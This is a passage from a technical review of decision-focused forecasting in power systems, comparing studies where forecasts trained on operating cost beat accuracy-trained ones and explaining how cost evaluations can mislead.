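Training looks for the *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> that would have given the lowest average operating cost in the past. For each past hour, binary variables force the day-ahead plan to follow the merit order, so no plant may run until every cheaper plant is at full output. The redispatch problem then adjusts the plan to actual net load and transmission limits. The operator can use the fitted rule for weeks or months before estimating it again.

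The merit-order condition slows the calculation, and Morales and colleagues tested what happens without it. In their example with a small inflexible generator and a larger flexible one, the rule trained without the condition raised costs by 6.08% compared with using the unadjusted forecast. When turning the flexible generator down saved its full cost, the increase was 64.61%. Training had raised the forecast by 45% on average because it allowed plans that scheduled the flexible generator first and then turned it down for free, but the merit order actually put the inflexible generator first. This directly supports the concern, raised earlier about progressive hedging, that training on plans an operator wouldn't choose can produce bad forecasts.

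Their larger test covered 28 European countries, each with one base plant and one peak plant. Base plants cost 8 to 12 euros per MWh to schedule, but 60 to 70 euros to turn up at short notice and 40 to 50 to turn down. Splitting the data by level of net load, which raised the saving as reported earlier, also cut training time from 2,128 seconds for one rule to 28 seconds for seven.

The prescriptions raised low forecasts, so the operator scheduled more cheap base power and needed fewer expensive increases on the day. At high net load, the correction flattened out because of transmission limits. With the ordinary forecast, the operator scheduled Germany's base plant at its full 46 GW, and redispatch then cut it to about 30 GW because the lines could not carry the rest. The prescription kept the plant near 30 GW from the start. As in the two-generator example, this part of the saving arose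 because the forecast compensated for transmission lines that the day-ahead model had left out.

Zhang, Wen and colleagues apply the same idea to a day-ahead market followed by a real-time market, and train a neural network to choose how much wind power to enter in the day-ahead market. They prove that the total cost is a piecewise linear function of the forecast when both markets are linear programs, so the slopes of their training loss are quick to calculate. Their test system has 9 buses, three generators and two wind farms of 105 MW each. Raising a generator's output at short notice costs $30 per MWh more than scheduling it ahead, while lowering it loses only $2 to $10 per MWh.

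| Method | RMSE (MW) | Average operating cost (dollars) | Time for the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast trained on squared error | 18 | 86,990 | 5 seconds |
| Forecast trained by differentiating through the optimiser | 33 | 86,347 | 5 seconds |
| Forecast of the 1/16 quantile | 29 | 85,154 | 5 seconds |
| Forecast trained on the new loss | 26 | 84,449 | 5 seconds |
| Stochastic optimiser with 50 scenarios | – | 84,362 | 64 minutes |

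The new loss saved 2.9% compared with squared error. The plain quantile forecast was trained without a dispatch model and achieved 72% of that saving. It also used a different type of forecasting model, so the choice of loss may not explain all of the remaining gap.

The stochastic optimiser was only $87, or 0.1%, cheaper than the best prescribed forecast. With 20 scenarios instead of 50, its cost rose to $84,478, slightly above the prescribed forecast's. These results support the claim that a well-chosen single number can do nearly as well as a full distribution. But the test had no on-off decisions and few binding constraints, and scheduling for several possible loads should help most with those. The 64 minutes of computing time covered every day in the test set, so one day's schedule took far less, although a real network with on-off decisions would take much longer.

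The saving depended heavily on how unequal the costs were. Zhang and colleagues found that the prescribed forecast saved 8% when raising output at short notice cost $60 per MWh more than scheduling it ahead, but 0.2% when the difference was $1. The network forecast less wind than expected at the $60 difference and more at the $1 difference. A forecast trained under one set of prices can therefore be biased in the wrong direction under another. An operator who relies on a biased forecast needs to watch short-notice prices and retrain the network when they change.

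### What operators do

Some operators already shift their forecasts by hand. The best-documented case is California, where the grid operator's market monitor described the practice in its annual report for 2019. Dias Garcia and colleagues cite the monitor as evidence that the operator routinely biases its forecasts upward.

Morales and colleagues consider their method a scientific basis for this practice, since it also raises many forecasts. But it does so for a different reason. Their model raises forecasts when net load is low, because base power is cheap, while California's staff adjust the forecast to get more units running and more ramping capacity. The model has no ramp limits or on-off decisions, so its results are not evidence that California's adjustments are the right size or come at the right hours.

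A manual adjustment lets experienced staff respond to something the software leaves out, such as a steep evening ramp or smoke that may cut solar output. But if the archive holds only the adjusted number, nobody can tell later whether an error came from the forecast or the adjustment. An operator who stores the raw forecast, the adjustment and the reason for it can run the raw and adjusted forecasts through closed-loop evaluation and see whether the adjustments saved money.

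*Forecasting Reserves*, from ESIG, an association of power-system engineers, describes dynamic reserves, which vary with expected conditions. Several utilities and system operators use dynamic reserves in planning studies, and some with high shares of renewable power are starting to use them in operations. ESIG expects simulations to help operators become familiar with the method and persuade the others who must agree to a change.

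### Who gains and who pays

Operating cost leaves out payments between buyers and sellers, which a biased forecast can change greatly. Suppose FERC's three plants sell into a market that clears against the operator's forecast and pays every seller the price of the most expensive plant in use. Actual load is 880 MW. With a correct forecast, plants A and B supply all of it, the price is $100 per MWh, and buyers pay $88,000 an hour.

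If the operator adds 40 MW, plant C enters the schedule for 20 MW and sets the price at $150 per MWh. Buyers pay $138,000 for 920 MWh the day before and get back $4,000 for the surplus 40 MWh, which sells for $100 per MWh on the day. Their bill rises by $46,000. If plants B and C can reduce output without losing money, the operating cost doesn't change, and the whole $46,000 goes from buyers to generators. A closed-loop evaluation would therefore show no added cost from the shift.

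A shift that brings an extra plant online can instead push prices down, so that the plant fails to cover its own costs. In the opening example, load is 580 MW on 60% of days. On those days the base plant sets the price at $20, and the slow plant earns $2,000 but spends $6,500. In US markets, the operator typically covers such a shortfall with a side payment called uplift and recovers the money from market participants, mostly buyers. Committing the plant may still be worth its cost, but the energy price doesn't include the part covered by uplift.

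In markets where buyers submit their own bids, such as PJM's day-ahead market, the operator's forecast has less direct influence on the price. Traders can also undo a predictable bias. If they know the operator adds 40 MW, they can sell 40 MWh at the day-ahead price and buy it back for less on the day. This brings the scheduled output back to 880 MW and removes the extra capacity the operator wanted.

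Sometimes the forecast's owner wants the same bias as the operator. The 1/16 quantile used in the 9-bus test maximises a wind producer's own profit at the first generator's prices, and it also lowered the system's cost. More often their interests differ. A retailer that buys power according to a published load forecast will buy too much if the forecast is deliberately high, and a battery owner may charge for a peak that does not occur.

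The operator can avoid most of these problems by publishing the unshifted forecast and applying the shift only inside the scheduling process. Outside users then get a forecast they can rely on. If the operator also publishes the size of each shift, buyers can see what they are paying for. The shift still affects prices, so an evaluation of a shifted forecast should report buyers' payments and uplift alongside operating cost.

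### When demand responds to the forecast

A forecast can also change the load it is meant to predict. A high load forecast raises the day-ahead price, and customers who see that price may use less. Ellinas, Kekatos and Tsaousoglou point out in *Decision-Focused Learning under Decision Dependent Uncertainty for Power Systems with Price-Responsive Demand* that this response systematically counteracts the forecast.

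In some cases no forecast can come true. With FERC's plants, the price is $100 per MWh at forecasts between 600 and 900 MW, and $150 above that. Suppose customers use 920 MW at a price of $100 and 880 MW at $150. A forecast of 920 MW leads to a load of 880 MW, and a forecast of 880 MW leads to a load of 920 MW. The one possible exception is a forecast of exactly 900 MW, where the market could set any price between $100 and $150. The forecasts of 880 and 920 MW have the same error, so the operator can't choose between them on accuracy, but their dispatch costs may differ.

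Ellinas and colleagues searched for the forecast with the lowest final cost on a standard test system, for periods of six time slots on 15 days. Customers could move up to 20% of their load into or out of any slot. For each candidate forecast, the researchers ran the day-ahead market, calculated how customers would respond to the prices, and ran redispatch. They tried 100 random candidates, then used a statistical model of the results to choose 20 more.

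The average cost was $790,896 with the default forecast and $658,302 with the best forecast found, a saving of 16.8%. Including the flexible customers directly in the day-ahead optimisation would have cost $601,124, so the best forecast achieved about 70% of the possible saving without any change to the dispatch software. The saving came from committing more but smaller units, which could follow the shifts in demand. Another comparison in the same work lists an improvement of 41.9% for the same settings, which doesn't match these costs.

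The saving also depends on the model's very high penalty of $10,000 for each MWh of curtailed renewable power. Ellinas and colleagues trace the default forecast's worst slot to curtailment, and the entire average saving equals the penalty on about 13 MWh. The saving could be much smaller if the penalty were closer to the energy price of around $40 per MWh.

A real operator would find the search hard to repeat. The method doesn't require data on customers' preferences, but it does require their responses to 120 different forecasts for the same day, and an operator observes the response to only one. The operator would first have to model customer behaviour from past prices and loads, and errors in that model would reduce the saving.

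Price-responsive demand also affects closed-loop evaluation. Archived load depends on that day's prices, which depended on the forecast in use. An evaluator who reruns the day with another forecast but keeps the archived load assumes that customers would have ignored the change in price. That is reasonable where most households pay a preset rate, but where many batteries, cars and factories follow the day-ahead price, the simulator needs to model their response after solving the day-ahead problem and before redispatch.

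## Evidence on when accuracy and cost rank forecasts differently

In most published comparisons, training a forecaster to minimize operating cost lowers that cost but raises the forecaster's statistical error. The savings range from about 0.1% to 30%, and much of that spread comes from differences in test systems and baselines rather than in training methods.

### More renewables and higher shortage prices

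Manoharan trained the same neural network twice on public data from European grids. For each zone, the network predicts the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of renewable output. One version minimised the energy score and took no account of cost, while the other minimised operating cost. In both, the operator schedules as if renewable output will be

$$c = \max(0,\ \mu - \kappa\sigma), \qquad \kappa = 1$$

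The operator thus counts on an output *c* of one standard deviation below the mean, and other plants meet the remaining load at the lowest cost. Once actual output is known, the operator pays 80 cost units for each MWh of shortfall below *c* and 5 for each MWh of surplus above it.

On a grid of four German zones, decision-focused training lowered cost by 2.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.65% to 3.02% over three training runs. Its energy score was 18.5% worse. On the larger grid of nine countries, Manoharan also varied the amount of renewable output and the shortage price:

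| Renewable output | Shortage price | Saving from decision-focused training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual level | 80 | 3.31 |
| 1.5 times as much | 80 | 4.93 |
| Twice as much | 80 | 5.19 |
| Actual level | 160 | 2.76 |
| Twice as much | 160 | 4.55 |

Forecast errors in megawatts grow with renewable output, so a better response to those errors saves more. Most of the increase in savings had already appeared when renewable output was 1.5 times its actual level.

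The savings were statistically significant over about 7,500 test hours per run. When Manoharan repeated the main significance calculations by resampling whole 24-hour blocks, the intervals became 1.9 to 2.7 times as wide but still excluded zero. Decision-focused training took roughly 5 to 40 times as long as accuracy-based training.

#### Would a tuned margin have done as well?

It seems odd that doubling the shortage price reduced the saving, since more unequal costs should favour training for cost. The fixed margin may explain it. Applied to renewable output, the rule from Lu and colleagues gives the best commitment as

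$$F(c^*) = \frac{\pi+5}{85}$$

where *F* is the cumulative distribution of renewable output and *π* is the marginal cost of the plant that would otherwise run. With normal errors, a *κ* of 1 corresponds to the 0.159 quantile, which is right only if *π* is about 8.5. Suppose instead that *π* is 30 and the standard deviation is 100 MW. The next table adds the penalties to the cost of replacing the renewable output that the operator chose not to count on.

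| Shortage price | Best *κ* | Expected cost per hour with *κ* = 1 | Expected cost per hour with the best *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.22 | 4,210 | 3,310 |
| 160 | 0.80 | 4,870 | 4,780 |

At a shortage price of 80, the fixed margin is far too large and tuning it saves 900 an hour, while at 160 it is nearly right and tuning saves only 90 an hour. A network trained on cost can correct the margin by changing its predictions of *μ* and *σ*, but training on accuracy does not reward such changes. Part of the measured saving from cost training may therefore come from correcting a badly chosen *κ*.

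The actual saving fell by only a sixth when the shortage price doubled, which suggests that the margin explains only part of it. The marginal cost in Manoharan's model also varies between hours and zones, so this example can't show how much of the saving came from the margin. Testing the accuracy-trained network with several values of *κ* on validation data would have settled this with little extra work. Manoharan kept *κ* at 1 throughout, so the saving of 2.76% to 5.19% is relative to an untuned baseline.

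#### Regaining accuracy at almost no cost

In another experiment on the German grid, Manoharan added the energy score to the cost-based loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{operating cost} + \lambda \times \text{energy score}$$

As *λ* rose from 0 to 1, the energy score improved by 12%, from 4.41 to 3.87. Average operating cost stayed between 792.6 and 793.3, a range of less than 0.1%, with no clear trend. Each setting had only one training run.

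This result does not show that accuracy is worthless, because the loss included cost throughout. The scheduling rule also makes such a result likely. A forecast with a mean of 500 MW and a standard deviation of 100 MW leads to the same 400 MW commitment as one with a mean of 450 MW and a standard deviation of 50 MW, but their energy scores differ. Adding the energy score to the loss favours the more accurate of such forecasts.

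The result supports combining the two losses when a forecast has other users, because some of the distortion from decision-focused training saves nothing.

### Links between locations

As described earlier, Manoharan put the value of representing links between zones at no more than 0.64%. That limit came from a stochastic optimiser with 20 scenarios, which might have been too few to represent rare combinations of errors. With 200 scenarios, the largest saving fell to 0.21%, and its confidence interval included zero.

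Adding ramp limits, spare capacity and a four-hour horizon didn't increase the value of the links either, and the largest saving fell from 0.64% to 0.41%. Manoharan also replaced the historical links with a Gaussian copula, a standard formula that reproduces correlations but understates how often extreme errors coincide. The copula did as well as the historical links when errors were their usual size, but with errors eight times as large, it raised cost by 0.90% compared with ignoring the links.

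In *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They forecast load at 11 points of a 14-bus network, using data from zones of a city in southern China. They trained on data from 2022 and tested on data from 2023. The operator buys reserve a day ahead and uses a distributionally robust optimiser, which plans for the worst load distribution within a set distance of the forecast scenarios.

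The scenarios came from three kinds of neural network: a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. For each kind, Zhou and colleagues trained either a separate model for each location or one joint model for all of them. They also trained a selector, a network that chooses which scenarios to pass to the optimiser. The table shows the average cost, which would have been $311,305 with a perfect forecast.

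| Network | Separate models, trained for accuracy | Joint model, trained for accuracy | Joint model, trained for cost | Joint model and selector, both trained for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 374,706 | 355,685 | 351,629 | 349,500 |
| GAN | 372,536 | 354,610 | 354,190 | 352,121 |
| Diffusion | 367,380 | 360,903 | 357,833 | 354,622 |

Zhou and colleagues report that decision-focused training, including the selector, saved 0.80% to 2.02% of the cost under a perfect forecast. As a share of the accuracy-trained joint model's cost, the savings were 0.70% to 1.74%. Training the scenario model for cost, without the trained selector, saved 0.12% to 1.14%. The 0.12% saving is too small to mean much without repeated training runs.

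Replacing separate models with a joint one saved more, between 1.8% and 5.1%, but hardly changed the mean absolute error, RMSE or pinball loss at each location. Those measures score each location separately, so an operator relying on them would have missed most of the available saving.

Manoharan objects that a joint model can also change the forecast for each location, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling the links between locations. The criticism is fair, but local accuracy changed only slightly, so better local forecasts probably don't explain most of the saving.

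The results more likely differ because the errors were correlated to different degrees. Suppose each of 11 loads has an error with a standard deviation of 10 MW. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 33 MW. If their correlation is 0.8, which is plausible within one city, it is about 100 MW. Independent scenarios would then represent only a third of the true uncertainty, and an optimiser using them could buy far too little reserve. Manoharan expected correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between his zones. For nine zones with the same 10 MW standard deviation and a correlation of 0.2, the total has a standard deviation of 48 MW, compared with 30 MW if the errors are treated as independent.

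The reserve rules differ too. Zhou and colleagues' operator can raise output on the day only by the reserve it bought in advance. In Manoharan's main test, plants can raise output up to their full capacity, so an operator that underestimates the total uncertainty can more easily cover a shortfall.

The choice of optimiser mattered more than either change to the forecasts. Zhou and colleagues also ran ordinary dispatch with a fixed percentage of reserve. Switching from that to the robust optimiser, while keeping the accuracy-trained forecasts, saved 7% to 21%. Tuning the reserve percentage might shrink this saving.

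### Less room to correct mistakes

The largest saving in operating cost comes from a very small system. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues, 2026) simulates a microgrid at the Politecnico di Milano with 23.5 kW of solar panels, a battery and up to 25 kW of electric-vehicle charging. The battery must follow its day-ahead schedule, so on the day the operator can only change the microgrid's exchange with the main grid, curtail solar output or leave load unserved.

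In one study, researchers trained separate neural networks for load and solar output, first on squared error and then on operating cost, and tested them over 64 days. They repeated the test with a smaller connection to the main grid.

| Grid connection | Training | Average load error (kW) | Average solar error (kW) | Unserved load (kWh) | Cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kW | Squared error | 1.945 | 0.471 | 20.4 | 1,887 |
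| 40 kW | Operating cost | 2.408 | 0.495 | 0 | 1,815 |
| 18 kW | Squared error | 1.945 | 0.471 | 279.4 | 2,859 |
| 18 kW | Operating cost | 2.101 | 0.738 | 33.5 | 1,984 |

Decision-focused training saved 3.78% with the larger connection and 30.60% with the smaller one. With perfect forecasts, the smaller connection would have raised cost by only 17 euros, or about 1%. But it made forecast errors very expensive, because the operator could no longer import enough power to make up for them.

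The whole saving in both cases comes from reducing unserved load. The model's penalty for unserved load is 4 euros per kWh, while the average purchase price is about 0.23 euros. With the smaller connection, avoiding 246 kWh of unserved load cut penalties by 983 euros, more than the total saving of 875 euros. If the penalty were 2 euros per kWh and the schedules stayed the same, the saving would be about 17%.

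Both the fixed battery schedule and the baseline favour decision-focused training. A real battery controller would probably discharge more when load was about to go unserved. Saleptsis and colleagues found that the cost-trained network overestimated load in critical periods, but they didn't test whether raising the accuracy-trained network's forecasts would have a similar effect.

With the larger connection, the cost-trained forecasts led to lower costs on only 37.5% of days. They raised costs slightly on most days but saved much more on a few bad ones. With the smaller connection, they lowered costs on 71.9% of days. An operator who tested for only a week or two on the larger connection could easily have picked the wrong forecaster.

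#### Batteries in homes

*Decision-focused learning for optimal PV-Battery scheduling* (Depoortere, Kazmi and Driesen, 2026) tested solar forecasts for 20 houses in Utrecht, each with a simulated battery. Prices varied by the hour. Each house could buy from and sell to the grid, so a poor forecast did not cause a shortage, but it meant the battery charged or discharged at the wrong time.

Average electricity cost over the test period was 376.6 euros with a neural network trained on squared error. Training a network from scratch on cost reduced this by 2.1%, to 368.7 euros. Further training the squared-error network on cost reduced the original 376.6 euros by 4.8%, to 358.7 euros. The study's headline savings of 3.6% and about 8% are percentage points on a scale from the cost with a perfect forecast to the cost without a battery, so they aren't percentages of the electricity bill.

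The cost-trained network with the lowest cost had an RMSE of 13.7% of peak output, against 8.2% for the accuracy-trained network. A forecast that repeated the previous day's solar output had almost the same RMSE, 13.8%, but led to a much higher cost of 393.1 euros.

The advantage was 11% in summer, 5% in spring and autumn, and 1% in winter, when there was little solar energy to store. It also shrank as Depoortere and colleagues added noise to the load forecast. With the noisiest load forecasts, a solar forecast trained from scratch on cost led to higher bills than one that repeated the previous day's output. A developer who trains one forecast on cost should therefore check the quality of the other forecasts used in the same schedule.

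The real saving may be smaller than 4.8%. Depoortere and colleagues chose when to stop training using test-set results, which favours the model whose test cost varies more. They also made the weather and load forecasts by adding noise to actual values.

#### A controller that learns to use the forecast

An inaccurate forecast can still be useful if the controller learns how much weight to give it. *Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management* (Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2026) adds load forecasts to a reinforcement-learning controller for a simulated Australian community of 1,000 households with batteries and hydrogen storage. The day-ahead forecast had a MAPE of 62.5%, and the 6-hour and 12-hour forecasts had higher squared errors than a constant forecast of the average load.

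Annual savings still rose 13.4%, from A$2,440 to A$2,766. The gain is only 33 cents per household and comes from a single training run, so it could be chance. The baseline controller had no forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show whether a more accurate forecast would have been better or worse.

### When over-commitment costs three times as much

*An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* shows how the price ratio can change the ranking of forecasts without any decision-focused training. It compares forecasts for a small solar installation at a charging station in Southampton. The most accurate forecast in the main test was a weighted combination of five models, one of which predicts output relative to the sunlight reaching the panels. The table gives penalties per unit of energy delivered.

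| Forecast | RMSE (W) | Penalty with equal prices | Penalty when over-commitment costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of five models | 139.9 | 0.316 | 0.668 |
| Sunlight-based model | 150.4 | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| Convolutional neural network | 150.2 | 0.364 | 0.749 |

When promising too much costs the same as promising too little, the combination and the sunlight-based model have almost the same penalty. When it costs three times as much, the sunlight-based model's penalty is 12% lower than the combination's, despite its higher RMSE. The convolutional network has almost the same RMSE as the sunlight-based model, but its penalty is 28% higher. In a second test, where the models always predicted later periods from earlier ones, the sunlight-based model's penalty is 13% lower than the combination's.

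The sunlight-based model's advantage may come partly from its lower forecasts. Its developers capped its training target, which affected about 10% of daylight hours and pulled the forecasts down. The combination's weights added up to slightly more than one, which pushed its forecasts up. Lower forecasts benefit an operator who pays more for over-commitment, although neither choice was a response to the penalty.

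None of the models was designed to forecast the 25% quantile, and the comparison used their forecasts without first shifting each one to its best level. It therefore shows only that RMSE is a poor guide for someone who must use the forecasts as issued.

### What accuracy is worth on large systems

Accuracy still matters despite these results. After its best shift of 133 MW, forecast A in the earlier example still cost $900 an hour, and reducing the standard deviation of its errors by 10% would save another $90 an hour. The shift saves more, but the operator can make it only once, while better weather data or a better model can keep lowering the remaining cost.

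On large systems, more accurate forecasts save a small percentage of costs but a large amount of money. *Economic Impact Analysis of Load Forecasting* (Ranaweera, Karady and Farmer, 1997) used simulation to estimate how load forecast errors affect a utility's operating cost. Hobbs's later results, described at the start, imply that reducing MAPE from 5% to 3% would save roughly 0.2% to 0.6% of variable generation cost. His upper estimate for a 10,000 MW utility is about 3 cents per MWh if average load is 6,000 MW.

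Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimates that improving solar forecasts is worth $87 million a year, or $0.13 per MWh of load. These figures imply an annual load of about 670 million MWh. If generation costs $30 per MWh, the saving is about 0.4% of generation cost. Decision-focused training saved more than this in most of the small test systems, but a large system spreads local errors over many customers and plants and has more ways to correct them.

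Decision-focused training may also save less on large systems. Depoortere and colleagues list earlier studies of forecasts trained for cost. The one on load forecasting for economic dispatch (Han, Yan and Li, 2021) reports a saving of 0.24% to 0.27%, and two on wind report about 10%. Wind is harder to predict than total load, so there is more regret to remove, but the studies also used different baselines and cost models.

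### When separate estimation does better

Even in theory, decision-focused training doesn't always do better than estimating the distribution of load or prices first and then choosing the best schedule for it. If the model is correct, this two-step approach can make better use of limited data.

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, analysed decisions whose cost is linear in the uncertain quantities, such as choosing between plants with uncertain prices. Suppose a developer has *n* days of data and a correctly specified price model. The error in the estimated price gap between two plants is then typically proportional to 1/√*n*. The operator chooses wrongly only if the true gap is about that small. If gaps of different sizes are about equally common near zero, the chance of this is also proportional to 1/√*n*, and so is the cost of each wrong choice.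 Average regret therefore falls in proportion to 1/*n*:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}}_{\text{chance of a wrong choice}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}}_{\text{cost of a wrong choice}} = \frac1n$$

Hu and colleagues prove that separate estimation can reduce regret faster than training directly on decision cost in this setting. One intuition is that decision cost changes only when the chosen plant changes, so training on it uses less of the information in each observed price. The result applies to price forecasts but not directly to load forecasts, because load enters the constraints.

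Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, consider a wider class of costs, including nonlinear ones. They show that if the model can represent the true distribution and there is enough data, estimating the distribution separately from the optimization leads to lower regret than integrating the two. If the model can't represent the true distribution, the ranking reverses.

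Suppose load errors are normal with a standard deviation of 100 MW, and the operator again needs the 0.909 quantile, which it must estimate from 100 independent past errors. It can estimate their mean and standard deviation and calculate the quantile from the normal formula, or it can choose the level that would have minimised past cost. The standard error of the estimated quantile is about 14 MW for the first method and 18 MW for the second. These estimation errors add an average of about 9 and 14 dollars an hour, respectively, to the 900 dollars an hour that the operator would incur even if it knew the exact quantile.

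Suppose the true distribution has a longer upper tail, and the best level is 160 MW above the mean instead of 133 MW. The level given by the normal formula stays 27 MW too low however much data the operator collects, and this error costs around 30 dollars an hour. Choosing the level from past costs avoids this lasting error. The inventory experiment by Donti and colleagues followed the same pattern.

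The theory may also explain the large gains in some of the power-system tests. A fixed safety margin or a point forecast of the mean can be a poor model of the operator's decision even when the network predicts well, and a forecaster trained to minimize cost can compensate for this.

### The results together

The table compares these results with the main ones from earlier sections. Percentage changes in regret or imbalance penalties are usually much larger than percentage changes in operating cost, so the last column names the measure. A dash means there is no comparable figure for the change in error.

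| Study | Test system | Baseline | Change in error | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoharan | 4 German zones | Energy-score training, fixed margin | Energy score +18.5% | Operating cost −2.82% |
| Manoharan | 9 countries | Energy-score training, fixed margin | – | Operating cost −2.76% to −5.19% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 14 buses, robust optimiser | Accuracy-trained joint scenarios | – | Operating cost −0.70% to −1.74%, including the selector |
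| Saleptsis and colleagues | Microgrid, 40 kW connection | Squared-error training | Average load error +24% | Operating cost −3.78% |
| Saleptsis and colleagues | Microgrid, 18 kW connection | Squared-error training | Average load error +8% | Operating cost −30.60% |
| Depoortere and colleagues | 20 homes with batteries | Squared-error training | RMSE +67% | Electricity cost −4.8% |
| *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* | One solar site, 3-to-1 penalties | Most accurate combination of models | RMSE +8% | Commitment penalty −12% |
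| Donti and colleagues | 24-hour schedule, PJM load | RMSE training | RMSE higher | Imbalance penalties −38.6% |
| Zhang, Wang and Hug | 30 buses | Squared-error training | MAPE +2% | Regret −13.7%; operating cost about −2.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | 39 buses | Accuracy-based training | Forecast error +73% | Regret −8.24% |
| Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth | 24 buses, unit commitment | Weights based on RMSE | RMSE +0.8% | Operating cost −1.8%; only −0.4% against a plain average |
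| Chen, Liu and Wu | 14 buses, unit commitment | Original forecasts and reserves | RMSE +10% | Operating cost −2.54%; +0.02% from changing forecasts alone |
| Zhang, Wen and colleagues | 9 buses, two markets | Squared-error training | RMSE +44% | Operating cost −2.9% |
| Morales and colleagues | 28 countries | Uncorrected operators' forecasts | – | Operating cost −4.75% |
| Meng and colleagues | One 100 MW battery | Accuracy-based training | RMSE +13% | Regret −24% |

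## How a cost comparison can mislead, and how to check it

Some of the savings in the table above depend as much on the evaluator's choices as on the forecasts. The largest saving, for example, would fall by almost half if the price of unserved load were halved. Other mistakes, such as leaving out a transmission limit or using weather data that wasn't available when the forecast was due, are not obvious from the final cost, but most have a simple check.

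### The price of unserved load

Suppose forecaster A leads to costs $2,000 lower than forecaster B's on each of 364 days. On the remaining day the two cost the same, except that A leaves 40 MWh more load unserved. A has saved $728,000 on the other days, so it wins if the value of lost load is below $18,200 per MWh and loses above that. In general, if *F* is the operating cost without the penalty for unserved load and *E* is the unserved energy, the break-even price is

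$$V^* = \frac{F_B - F_A}{E_A - E_B}$$

Published values lie on both sides of $18,200. MISO (2024), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, recommended raising its own value from $3,500 to $10,000. FERC approved the increase in April 2025 (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*). The Texas figures below come from *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), a customer survey by the consultancy Brattle for the state's main grid operator.

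| Source of the value | Value of lost load (dollars per MWh) | A's saving over the year (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| MISO, old value | 3,500 | 588,000 |
| MISO, new value | 10,000 | 328,000 |
| Texas, four-hour outage | 13,340 | 194,400 |
| Texas, two-hour outage | 21,326 | −125,040 |
| Texas, one-hour outage | 35,685 | −699,400 |
| Texas, one-hour outage, without customers connected directly to the transmission grid | 61,394 | −1,727,760 |

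Even within the Texas study, which forecast wins depends on whether the outage lasts two hours or four. The last row may be the most relevant to a shortage, because Texas grid companies generally don't disconnect large customers on the transmission grid. Brattle puts the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary one-hour value at roughly $25,000 to $53,000. The average also combines values ranging from $3,964 for households to $666,907 for small businesses, which use little electricity but lose a lot when it fails. In Europe, the choice of estimation method alone can change the result fivefold, according to *Security of EU electricity supply* (2024), a report by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

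These values also serve different purposes. MISO's value affects market prices during shortages, while the Texas operator recommended the one-hour value of about $35,000 for planning. An evaluator should calculate the main result with the local planning value, then repeat the comparison at prices from about $3,500 to $60,000 and report the break-even price. The formula holds only if the schedules stay the same. If the value of lost load is also used in the day-ahead problem, the evaluator must run a new simulation for each price. If it was used to train a forecaster, the evaluator should retrain that forecaster too.

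Varying a price also shows little if the price applies to almost nothing in the model, which is another reason to report unserved MWh. In Manoharan's test of links between zones, varying the price of unserved load from 1,000 to 9,000 changed the saving by less than 0.001 percentage points, while varying the curtailment price from 100 to 600 changed it from 0.72% to 0.34%. His model covers most shortfalls at a separate shortage price, so there was probably almost no unserved load for the first price to apply to.

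#### With and without the worst days

Leaving out the one bad day makes A the winner at every price. This shows that the ranking depends on a single day, but it doesn't make A the better forecaster, because customers did lose power that day. An evaluator can show this dependence by reporting the result with and without, say, the ten days on which the two costs differ most. The evaluator must drop the same dates for both forecasters, since dropping only the days that were expensive under A would favour A.

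A single bad day also makes the confidence interval very wide. In the earlier block bootstrap, with 14-day blocks, over a third of the resampled years omit the bad day and about a quarter contain it at least twice. At $10,000 per MWh, A saves $730,000 in the years without it and loses money in the years that repeat it. The interval therefore includes zero, even though A was cheaper on 364 days. Simulating heat waves and cold spells from other years gives better evidence about rare shortages than resampling a single year.

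### Constraints missing from the simulator

Suppose net load rises by 300 MW between 5 and 6 p.m., and the running plants can raise their output by only 200 MW in an hour. Forecaster B predicts the steep rise, so the operator starts another plant for $3,000. Forecaster A misses it, so the operator has to buy 100 MWh from fast plants that cost $115 per MWh more. On the real grid, B's forecast saves $8,500. In a simulator without ramp limits, the running plants cover the whole rise, so the extra start is unnecessary and A's forecast appears $3,000 cheaper.

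Omitted constraints usually make the simulated system too flexible. The evaluator can test for this by running the simulator with the operator's archived forecasts and comparing the result with what happened. If fast plants ran for 400 hours in reality but only 50 in the simulation, something is missing from the simulator. The evaluator can also compare the total fuel cost, the number of starts and the hours in which each line was full.

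The next check is to add the missing constraints one at a time and see whether the ranking of forecasts changes. If the full model is too slow to run for a whole year, a sample of ordinary days plus the most expensive ones is enough. Missing constraints also matter in training, where leaving out the network produced forecast weights that did worse than a plain average.

A simulator can also have the right constraints but the wrong parameter values. In *E2E-AT*, Xu, Wang and Teng (2024) trained a neural network on dispatch cost for a 14-bus network with synthetic Texas load data. In the redispatch problem, they then changed the lines' susceptances, which determine how power divides between parallel routes. Random changes of up to 5% raised the cost from 201.6 to 267.2 in the model's units, and changes of up to 15% raised it to 655.5. The most damaging changes their search found within the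 15% limit raised it to 3,468.4, about 17 times the original cost.

Training the network on altered susceptances as well as the correct ones made it much less sensitive to such changes. The cost with the correct values rose by 6%, to 214.0, but random changes of up to 15% now raised it only to 222.9, and the most damaging changes to 453.2. An evaluator can run the same kind of test on any uncertain number in the simulator, including fuel prices and ramp rates. If plausible changes reverse the ranking of the forecasts, the comparison is inconclusive.

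### An experiment that cannot detect the effect

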